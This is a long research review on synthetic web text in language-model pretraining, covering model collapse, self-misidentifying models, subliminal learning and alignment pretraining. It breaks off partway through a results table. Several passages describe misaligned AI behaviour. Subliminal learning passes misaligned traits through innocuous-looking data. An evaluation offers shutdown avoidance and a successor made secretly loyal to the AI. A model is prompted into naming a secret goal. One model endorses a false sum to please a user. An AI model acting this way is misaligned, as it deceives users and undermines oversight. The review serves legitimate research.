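next data = α × new model's output + β × previous data + γ × original data

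But its proofs set β and γ to zero, so they describe a case where all earlier text disappears whenever a new model comes out. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed a misprint on this point.

### Keeping the old data

Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots when it adds new ones, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the old data with model-generated text and adding the generated text to it. They pretrained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new collection of the same size. Error on held-out stories rose over the generations when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when both were kept.

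Adding stories also makes the training set bigger, so another experiment replaced the old stories with an equally large set of purely synthetic ones. The error still rose, though more slowly. It also rose faster when the models generated text with less randomness, which supports the suspicion about beam search. The "real" stories in these experiments came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results show how far models drift from a starting collection, not from human writing in particular.

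For a mathematical explanation, Gerstgrasser and colleagues turned to linear regression. Each round supplies T examples with d input variables and noise of variance σ². The first model learns from real answers, and each later model learns from answers that include those of its predecessors. The expected error of the nth model, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

data replaced: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

data accumulated: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

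The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many terms it has. The data from round i make up 1/i of the training set when they are added, so their noise moves the fitted line only 1/i as far as it would if they were the whole set, and the squared error grows by 1/i². The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
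|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No end | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models. The bound is less certain for neural networks. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models, whose error still rose slowly when data accumulated.

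The bound means the error can't grow indefinitely, but the synthetic data still does harm. After many rounds the error is 64% higher than the first model's, so a developer would have done better to ignore every synthetic example. If the added data had been real, the error would have kept falling.

### A floor under the error

The dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a series of models collapses if the error grows without limit. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use the term when a model trained on partly synthetic data stops improving as the dataset grows. Both results can be true of the same corpus, because error can stop falling without growing indefinitely.

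Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse linear regression, but in a single round of training. A share p of the n examples is synthetic, and its answers follow a slightly wrong rule. For large datasets,

test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic rule's answers and the true ones. More data reduces the first term but has no effect on the second, which sets a floor.

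The paper's best-known claim, that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, is correct, but the damage at that level is tiny. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% share puts the floor at 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per input variable. At the 32.8% share that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English pages, the floor is 0.108, and the ordinary error falls to it at about nine examples per variable.

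Partial filtering helps greatly because the share is squared. Filtering those pages with Open Pangram would reduce the synthetic share to 12.3%, which would lower the floor by a factor of about seven if the pages it misses are no less accurate than the ones it catches.

The error floor exists only if the synthetic answers stay wrong in the same way as the data grows. In the regression by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, synthetic answers are wrong only because the earlier model had limited data, and these errors don't consistently lean in any direction. A false claim that many chatbots repeat is closer to the error in *Strong Model Collapse*, and collecting more chatbot articles would only add copies of it.

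The same theory predicts that poor synthetic data harms larger models more, up to the size at which a model can fit every training example exactly. Beyond that size, it may harm them less. In a test on language, Dohmatob and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and imitations of them. Even moderate amounts of imitation slowed the models' improvement as the training set grew. The researchers expect an eventual plateau, but the experiment showed only the slowdown. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, describes other gradual forms of decline, including the loss of particular skills.

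### When nobody knows which text is synthetic

A developer who could identify the synthetic examples could give them less weight or none. With an unlabelled crawl, developers usually treat all examples equally and choose the model that fits them best, which theorists call empirical risk minimisation. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) asked how well this works when a share α of each round's new data comes from the previous model and the rest is real.

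Their simplest problem is estimating an average. After t rounds, the variance of the estimate is, up to a constant factor,

1/t + 1/t² + 1/t^(2(1 − α))

If α is at most one half, the variance falls in proportion to 1/t, as it would with clean data. Above one half, the last term dominates and the variance falls more slowly. At 75%, it falls as 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. At 100%, it no longer falls and settles at π²/6 times its starting value, the same constant as before.

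In this model, contamination also increases variance when the synthetic share, α, is below one half. The equations imply a long-run variance of 1/(1 − 2α) times the value for clean data, which is 2.9 times at a share of 32.8%. Deleting the synthetic examples with an accurate detector would leave a third less data, but would reduce the variance to 1.5 times the clean value.

The share α refers to the text that arrives between one model and the next, so new pages are a better guide to it than existing ones. The detector that Dolezal and colleagues used flagged about 35% of new sites, and Graphite estimates that about half of new articles are AI-generated, which equals the threshold. But the threshold may not apply to the web, because the synthetic data in this analysis contain only the previous model's own estimate.

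The results are worse for classification. Amin and colleagues construct a simple problem, finding the point on a line that separates two classes, in which empirical risk minimisation stops improving once α exceeds one half. They also prove that other algorithms can learn the right answer at any level of contamination, though the proof does not account for how much computation these algorithms would need.

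The web also contains the output of many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models that learn from one another as a network. In a wide range of settings, a model collapses only if it trains, directly or through other models, on the output of models that receive no data from a stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can avoid collapse if the model that wrote the text had stable sources.

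### Which assumptions fit a crawl?

| Result | What it assumes | How well that fits a crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues: variety falls to zero | Each model learns only from the output of the one before | Badly, because old pages stay and people keep writing |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues: error stays bounded | The original data remain, and synthetic errors are random | Well for the data, less well for the errors |
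| Dohmatob and colleagues: error stops falling | A fixed share of the data is wrong in a consistent way | Plausibly, for false claims that many pages repeat |
| Amin and colleagues: learning slows down, and can stall above one half | Real and synthetic data arrive together without labels, and the synthetic part adds no information | Well for the mixing, badly for the content |

Total collapse is the least realistic of these outcomes. Corpora such as Olmo 3's combine snapshots from many years, and the experiment in *Nature* suggests that keeping even 10% of the real text makes a large difference. Slower improvement is a more credible worry because it requires only a lasting share of text with consistent errors.

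The size of that effect would depend on what people do before they publish, which all four theoretical models leave out. A plumber who asks a chatbot for a web page supplies prices, opening hours and the names of nearby towns, which the chatbot didn't have. Some people check a draft and discard it if it is wrong, while others publish hundreds of posts that nobody has read. A page like the plumber's may teach a new language model something, but the unread posts are much closer to the synthetic data in the theoretical models. The formulas can't give a number for the web without data on how much of each kind of text it contains.

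### Newer crawls against older ones

In 2024, Hugging Face ran the earliest large experiment on real crawls. It had noticed that some Common Crawl snapshots produced better models than others, so it trained two models on each of the 96 snapshots behind FineWeb. Each of the 192 models had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens.

Models trained on the last few snapshots did well, and Hugging Face wondered whether chatbot text was helping. To estimate roughly how much there was, it counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT was known to favour, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their combined frequency was roughly constant until a snapshot from early 2023 and then rose steeply. Later snapshots therefore seemed to contain more synthetic text, but they did not seem to be worse for training. Hugging Face concluded only that the text did not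 seem to do drastic harm, and warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. Snapshots differ in the sites they cover and in many other ways, and Hugging Face could not explain why some of the older ones did so badly. An unrelated improvement could therefore hide harm from synthetic text. Synthetic text was also much less common in early 2024, when growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply it made up about 5–7% of pages, compared with 24% in August 2026. In a much smaller fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text.

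### How much junk can a large model absorb?

A second line of evidence comes from text much worse than anything a chatbot writes. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The smallest models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough.

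The researchers then added two kinds of junk: random strings of letters, and additional web pages with their words in random order. Large models tolerated both, and even learned something from the shuffled pages, which still show that words like "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when shuffled pages outnumbered ordinary ones eight to one, and in that case the gap was still closing.

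Mohri and colleagues estimate from runs with larger samples that training on all of Common Crawl up to 2022 would work better than training on the data left by a standard set of filters once a developer used about 10^30 arithmetic operations for training. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, so filtering still helps for now. They reason that a large enough model can process junk separately from good text because the two look different.

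This makes the result less reassuring for synthetic text, which is mostly fluent and well organised. Mohri and colleagues expect harm from text that looks good but gives wrong answers, such as repeated statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen. The same kind of error produces the floor in *Strong Model Collapse*. Mohri and colleagues searched their pages for material on exam questions in four subjects and found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it. But the pages all date from before 2023, and the researchers say it is unclear whether AI-generated content will be harmful.

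The answer probably depends on how often chatbot pages are wrong and on whether a model can tell them apart from other pages. Most of the planted documents that Zhang and colleagues checked contained errors, though ordinary chatbot articles are probably much more accurate. Pangram's detector shows that a language model can learn to recognise chatbot prose. A large model might learn to do the same during pretraining and rely less on the claims in such pages. Mohri and colleagues did not test whether this happens. If it does, small models would benefit least.

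### Why success with deliberate synthetic data does not settle the question

Controlled studies that vary the share of synthetic text mostly use text generated for the experiment. The largest, Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), trained more than 1,000 models on natural web text, rephrased web text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained on natural text. With a large data budget, models trained on a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same error on held-out text five to ten times as fast as those trained on natural text. Models trained only on textbook-style text did notably worse in many subject areas, especially with small budgets. The best share of rephrased text was usually about 30%.

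The 30% figure is close to the synthetic share of English pages in August 2026, but it applies to rewrites of existing pages that a developer requested for training, so it doesn't show that the web's own mix is good for training. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) show how much such results depend on the kind of rewrite requested. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half from web pages with high scores for educational value and half from a small model's rewrites of such pages. The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks for different kinds of rewrite.

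| Second half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| Textbook-style extracts of facts | 11.81 |
| More of the same web pages, with no synthetic text | 11.82 |

The scores vary by 3.5 points, although the generator and the source pages were the same. Every kind of rewrite except the extracts scored higher than using more of the same pages, so even plain paraphrasing did no damage here. But DCLM, a better web corpus, scored 13.77 on its own, and neither the paraphrases nor the summaries matched it. Most people who publish chatbot articles ask for ordinary prose, and hardly anyone asks for a worked mathematics problem based on somebody else's page.

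The quality of the source pages also matters. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages with low educational scores as tutorials and mixed them with other low-scoring pages. A model trained on this mix scored 9.63, compared with 14.30 when both halves came from high-scoring pages. Rewriting still helped a little, since the low-scoring pages alone gave 8.83. These rewrites were based on published pages, whereas a chatbot article may be based on a one-line request.

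Niklaus and colleagues had several models generate mathematics problems for training, and found that variety mattered more than following instructions closely. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time in a sample of 1,000, but 76% of its outputs in a larger sample opened with the same word. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, but its text was more varied, and models trained on it performed better. Web pages written by a few popular chatbots could be similarly repetitive, particularly on networks of related sites like the one He and Govindan found. A developer who sees repetition in data generated for training can change the prompt or the generator, but can only keep or delete pages from a crawl.

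Niklaus and colleagues also varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%. Scores beat the DCLM baseline at every share they tested and peaked between 60% and 80%. All four structured formats they tested without natural text scored worse than when mixed with it. Tutorials, for example, scored 12.32 alone and 14.30 in the mixture. These results agree with the theory that some real data prevents most of the damage, and show that the synthetic share alone is a poor predictor of harm.

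The averages also mask lower scores on two tests of everyday situations, HellaSwag and PIQA. Models trained on the structured rewrites did worse on these than the DCLM model, but better on factual questions and reading comprehension. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the narrower range of language in the rewrites. Collapse theory likewise predicts that models lose rare and varied content first, which standard benchmarks detect poorly because they mostly test common knowledge.

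A more direct experiment would start with a crawl from 2026 and use an accurate detector to separate its synthetic pages from its human ones. Researchers could then train otherwise identical models on different proportions of the two, matching the pages by subject and length so that the synthetic share was the main difference. They would need to test the models on rare facts and unusual kinds of writing as well as the usual benchmarks. They would also need to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, since both *Strong Model Collapse* and the junk experiments suggest that the effect changes with size.

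## Does it change a new model's identity, style and opinions?

A model can pick up another chatbot's name or manner from its training data and still score well on every benchmark. The clearest sign is when an assistant names a rival's product when asked what it is. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, gives several examples. DeepSeek V3 identifies itself as ChatGPT. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude in reply to "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, has called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.

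Each model in the survey received 32 short questions, some of them several times, in English and Chinese, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that normally include the assistant's name). Of the 102 models, 38 identified themselves as a different model at least once, either in the reply or in the reasoning before it. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a wrong name only in Chinese.

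Other studies report lower figures. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found the problem in 7 of 27 models. *Just Ask* (2026) found it in 11 of 41, and those models named OpenAI more often than any other developer. The studies used different questions, and a model that is asked more of them has more chances to give a wrong answer, so the figures don't show whether the problem has grown.

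A developer can also quickly correct the name a model gives. *Unprompted, Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in 40% of direct queries* reports that the model called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July 2026 and in none three days later, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers. A model that gives the right name may therefore have the same training data as one that gives the wrong name.

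### Where the wrong name comes from

A new model may call itself ChatGPT because the web contains many copied chatbot answers, from which a base model learns that assistants often introduce themselves with "I am ChatGPT". DeepSeek gives roughly this explanation for V3. In a statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company writes that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

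Alternatively, a developer may have deliberately trained on a rival's output, which is known as distillation. According to the survey, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected DeepSeek of something similar. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in the web explanation. It told the referees of its R1 paper that the model had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

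It is also possible that a model without a clear name of its own uses the name of the best-known assistant. A commenter on the survey reports that some models trained on text from before 2022, and given no name afterwards, call themselves Siri or Alexa. If so, human-written articles about ChatGPT would be enough to make a newer model call itself ChatGPT, and removing synthetic text from the corpus would not help.

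| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Chatbot answers on the web | Wrong names become rarer when the developer removes synthetic pages |
| Distillation | Two models are unusually alike on particular prompts, or share details that are rare on the web |
| Default to the best-known assistant | Wrong names persist without synthetic pages, and follow each assistant's fame in the language of the question |

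Some evidence suggests distillation by DeepSeek. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained classifiers to tell popular chatbots' answers apart. On prompts from the OpenHermes collection, a small classifier could not separate DeepSeek-V3 from GPT-4o (48.7% errors, where guessing gives 50%), and a much stronger one still made 30% errors. The two models were much easier to tell apart on two other sets of prompts. A general resemblance picked up from the web should have appeared on all three sets, so Mansour and Heckel suspect that DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. DeepSeek's statement could still be accurate, because it concerns the base model.

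The evidence on Kimi K3 is harder to interpret. The researchers who tested it reasoned that if a model had learned Claude as a separate character, telling it "you are Claude" should bring out Claude's habits. The table shows how often certain habits appeared in replies to questions that rewarded lying.

| Model | A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | An em-dash |
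|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM 5.2 told it is Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi K3 told it is Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, moved towards a caricature of Claude, using phrases and punctuation that Claude itself hardly used here. Kimi K3 barely changed, although it was the one that had called itself Claude without prompting. The researchers conclude that any Claude text in its training data had merged into a single default character. They chose the phrases by hand and describe the analysis as exploratory.

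They also cite a study by Ryan Greenblatt in which K3 produced Claude's dated version identifiers, which Claude models do not use when describing themselves. Records of paid access to Claude would contain these identifiers, but public code and documentation contain them too. A commenter adds that a developer who distils Claude could replace its name in the data. The same replacement across a web crawl would corrupt genuine articles about Claude, so web text explains a leftover name somewhat better than careful distillation does.

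Li, Zhuang and colleagues compared the outputs of the models that gave wrong names, found them clearly different, and attributed the errors to hallucination. These differences make it unlikely that one model was a relabelled copy of another. The models may still have learned the wrong names from chatbot answers on the web, because training on those answers would not make their outputs identical.

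A direct test would be to pretrain two base models on the same crawl, one with its synthetic pages and one without, keeping the human-written articles about chatbots in both. Both models would then go through the same assistant training, with no assistant name in the data, and be asked who they are. None of these studies ran this test. The evidence linking synthetic web text to models giving the wrong name consists of correlation and DeepSeek's own account.

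### Refusals in base models

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, so a base model that refuses before this training might have learned to do so from chatbot text. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and to the chat models built from them. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

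Meta trained one of the three, LLaMA 1, on web text collected before ChatGPT's release, and the model still refused about half the harmful requests. Synthetic text is therefore not necessary for refusals. Human writing may be enough, since it includes many examples of assistants turning down improper requests.

Chatbot text may still affect how models phrase refusals. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while those of the two newer base models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, often read like a chatbot's. Kissane and colleagues also computed a "refusal direction" for each model, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and on harmless instructions. Removing this direction stopped Qwen and Gemma from refusing but did not work on the LLaMA 1 base model.

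The comparison has only one model from before ChatGPT, and that model was weaker overall. The newer developers' data also differed in other ways. Commenters pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus, and that the next version of Qwen had deliberate synthetic data and instruction examples in its pretraining. One comment describes a later check in which Pythia 12B, an open model trained on a documented older corpus, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful assistant, it refused all of them, often with a reply that it did not understand. All of this evidence is correlational, and it shows that a base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt.

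### Style and diversity

Words that chatbots use unusually often have become more common on the web since early 2023, as Hugging Face's count of "delve" and similar terms showed. A base model learns to match the word frequencies of its corpus. If synthetic pages made up 32.8% of a corpus and all used "additionally" as often as the AI-edited text that Shan and colleagues studied, the word would be about 2.7 times as common in the corpus as in human writing, and a base model should overuse it accordingly. This is a prediction, because the researchers counted words in texts and did not measure the output of models trained on them.

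In Dolezal and colleagues' monthly samples of new websites, pages that the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and their average score for positive tone was 107% higher (0.70 against 0.34). In months with more synthetic text, the pages as a whole were also more similar in meaning and more positive.

The similarity scores were low for both groups, at 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where identical meanings score 1, so the synthetic pages were still very varied. Differences in genre could explain part of both results. He and Govindan found that generated sites more often sell something, and advertising is usually cheerful whether a person or a model writes it.

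Dolezal and colleagues did not find a significant loss of stylistic diversity, although 83% of the American adults they surveyed leaned towards believing there was one. The correlation between the amount of synthetic text and similarity of style was 0.24. With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation of that size could be chance or a modest real effect.

#### Fingerprints that survive pretraining

Mansour and Heckel provide the only evidence here from models pretrained on web text. They began with seven open corpora that different teams had made from Common Crawl, and found that each had recognisable features. A small classifier given single texts from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb identified the right source 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Two machine learning researchers who tried to tell C4 from FineWeb were right 63% of the time, while the classifier was right 88% of the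 time.

They then tested three base models, each pretrained on a different corpus: RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. Each model generated texts from a single opening token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.15% of these texts to the right corpus. Its accuracy on real texts from the corpora was 89.76%, so the models had reproduced the fingerprints nearly intact.

These fingerprints came from how each team filtered and formatted its pages, not from synthetic text. DCLM's text extractor, for example, puts many blank lines between sentences, and FineWeb-Edu is mostly about science and education. But if pretraining preserves differences this subtle, it should also preserve the more distinctive style of chatbots.

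Mansour and Heckel used the same method to classify random output from two models whose developers had published their mixture of sources. Each source appeared in the output in roughly the same proportion as in the training data. A base model trained on a corpus that is one-third synthetic might therefore produce chatbot-like text about a third of the time when it has no other guidance. A prompt in a clearly human style should lower that share, and later training as an assistant will change the model's style again.

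### Opinions and preferences

Research on inherited opinions mostly concerns fine-tuning. In 2024 Ze Wang and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output and reported that its political slant moved further to the right over the generations. This shows that slant can build up in one small, old model trained on its own text, but not that it builds up through synthetic text on the web.

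An experiment called phantom transfer used text closer to ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues instructed a model to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and had it answer everyday requests. They removed every answer that referred to the favoured subject, using fixed rules and a language model that looked for subtle hints. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model on the remaining answers, and the model still began to name the favoured subject more often.

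The preference can also pass to a model from a different family. Later work, which Feng and colleagues summarise, found that the filtered answers kept faint traces of the preference that people and language models could often spot. The new model was probably learning from these traces as it would from any slightly slanted text. Synthetic web pages could pass on a preference in the same way if many of them shared it. But each of these training sets came from one model with a single strong preference, while a crawl mixes human writing with text from many models, produced with many prompts and for many purposes.

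A model's political answers can also depend on which assistant it is told it is. GLM 5.2 gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on subjects that are sensitive in China by default, and to 85% when told it was Claude. Describing its developer only as a Western laboratory raised the share to between 62% and 81%, so the name mattered largely because of the country it suggested. Alibaba's Qwen3 gave no uncensored answers under any name. These tests used finished models, so they do not show whether GLM learned the association from web pages, from distillation or in later training.

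Models may also prefer synthetic text when they choose between options. Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that when several language models chose between two products or two academic papers, they favoured the one described by a language model, and more strongly than people did. The tests did not show that this preference came from web text. If the models that grade pages for quality filters share this preference, those filters would admit more synthetic text into the next corpus.

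### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. The experiment has five steps:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. Have it continue lists of random-looking numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
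4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* that the student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour this way.

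The usual explanation depends on the two models' starting weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The teacher's preference for owls slightly changes the probability of everything it writes, including digits. When a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those small changes, its weights can shift in a direction that also produces the preference. In a student with different starting weights, learning the same changes in digits need not produce a preference for owls.

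Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with prose. The teacher and student were again the same model, GPT-4.1 nano. The teacher paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects other than animals, and the researchers kept only faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and its preference for eagles by 11.1, but the increases for three other animals were small or insignificant. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Checking what a text means would therefore not reveal the problem.

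#### Does the starting model have to be the same?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small base models and found some transfer even when the starting weights differed. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical size of the increase among those students. Every row except the last compares 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, an open model.

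| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

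Transfer can therefore happen without a shared start, but the effect is typically far smaller. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after fine-tuning so long that the student had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

Strong transfer requires the two models to share starting weights. Developers usually begin pretraining from new random weights, so a new model usually doesn't share them with the chatbots that wrote its web text. Tang and colleagues also found that Pythia models passed on and acquired preferences through number lists only weakly until late in pretraining.

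#### Fine-tuning method and amount of data

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, gave another reason for doubt. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on context. In one set-up, a student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one from its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

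Feng and colleagues showed that the dependence on LoRA came partly from having too little data. When trained on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA addition named the cat 87% of the time, and a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Pretraining changes every weight and uses far more text than that, so the LoRA result alone doesn't justify dismissing the risk.

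#### What this implies for mixed web text

Subliminal learning is unlikely to be an important way for a new model to pick up traits from ordinary web pages. The models that wrote the synthetic pages in a crawl started from different weights than the new model. They also followed many different instructions, so there is no reason to expect their hidden signals to point the same way. Human pages dilute those signals further.

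Dilution does not always help, though. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026), a student model fine-tuned on 5,000 number lists from a German-speaking teacher never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from a normal teacher, the student answered in German 72% of the time, but only to prompts containing the name "Michael", which had marked the original 5,000. The effect vanished when they removed the name, so it needs a feature that consistently separates one group of texts from otherwise similar ones. A template shared by a group of generated sites might be such a feature, but nobody has shown the effect in pretraining.

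The risk is greater for a developer that updates an existing base model rather than training one from scratch. If the company's chatbot was built on the same base model and wrote many of the pages in a new crawl, the teacher and student would be closely related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the signal in number lists carried over between two versions of OLMo 3, though more weakly than within one version. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce this risk by using their watermark keys to find and remove marked pages that their models wrote.

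## Can it make a new model more or less aligned?

The web is full of accounts of how AI systems behave, including science fiction about murderous computers, research papers on deceptive models and conversations copied from chatbots. Developers want an aligned assistant, meaning one that respects the intentions of its users and developers and doesn't deceive people, resist being shut down or seek power. Some researchers suspect that a corpus full of misaligned AI characters makes a new model more likely to behave like them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the main test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They call the idea self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they borrow from the AI researcher Alex Turner.

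### How a corpus could shape an assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, real and fictional, because predicting text requires it. For example, a base model can continue a story about a jealous colleague only if it can predict what a jealous colleague would do. To get an assistant, developers give the model a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant and have it write the assistant's part. Post-training then makes some characters more likely in that part and others less likely. On this account, developers select and refine a character that the base model could already imitate. They start from what Tice and colleagues call the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant.

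Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, cite several experiments that fit this account. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown it doing so. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that answer. The test shows where the model gets its material for a misaligned AI, but it doesn't measure how often the model would act as one, because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal.

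Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that 3 + 5 is 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a model imitating its character badly. They may be right, but that explanation makes the theory harder to refute, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers.

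If the account is broadly correct, synthetic text could affect the alignment prior either by describing how an assistant might behave, as in a generated article about rogue AI, or by showing an assistant at work, as in a copied chatbot conversation. Marks and colleagues expect, for example, that an assistant whose developer did not try to shape its emotional expression would mostly mimic what was common in its pretraining text, especially the emotions expressed by earlier assistants. The experiments below mostly concern descriptions.

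### The *Alignment Pretraining* experiment

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Pretraining took 500 billion tokens from the DCLM corpus. Midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text that completes the base model, took another 50 billion. The training text differed in what it contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary text, including whatever it said about AI.
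- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed documents that discussed AI or mentioned intelligent machines and other non-human characters in a negative way. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and other documents from the same corpus took their place.
- A third model trained on the ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of its tokens.
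- A fourth trained on the ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents about aligned AI.

Language models wrote the nearly 15 million documents added across the two versions. The documents are research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Each describes an AI in a difficult situation, what it chose to do and why it avoided the alternative.

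To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on material about AI safety, 2,671 from articles and podcasts and 1,503 from a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action, and the misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents cover the same situations as the article and podcast questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each version. The textbook questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

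| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
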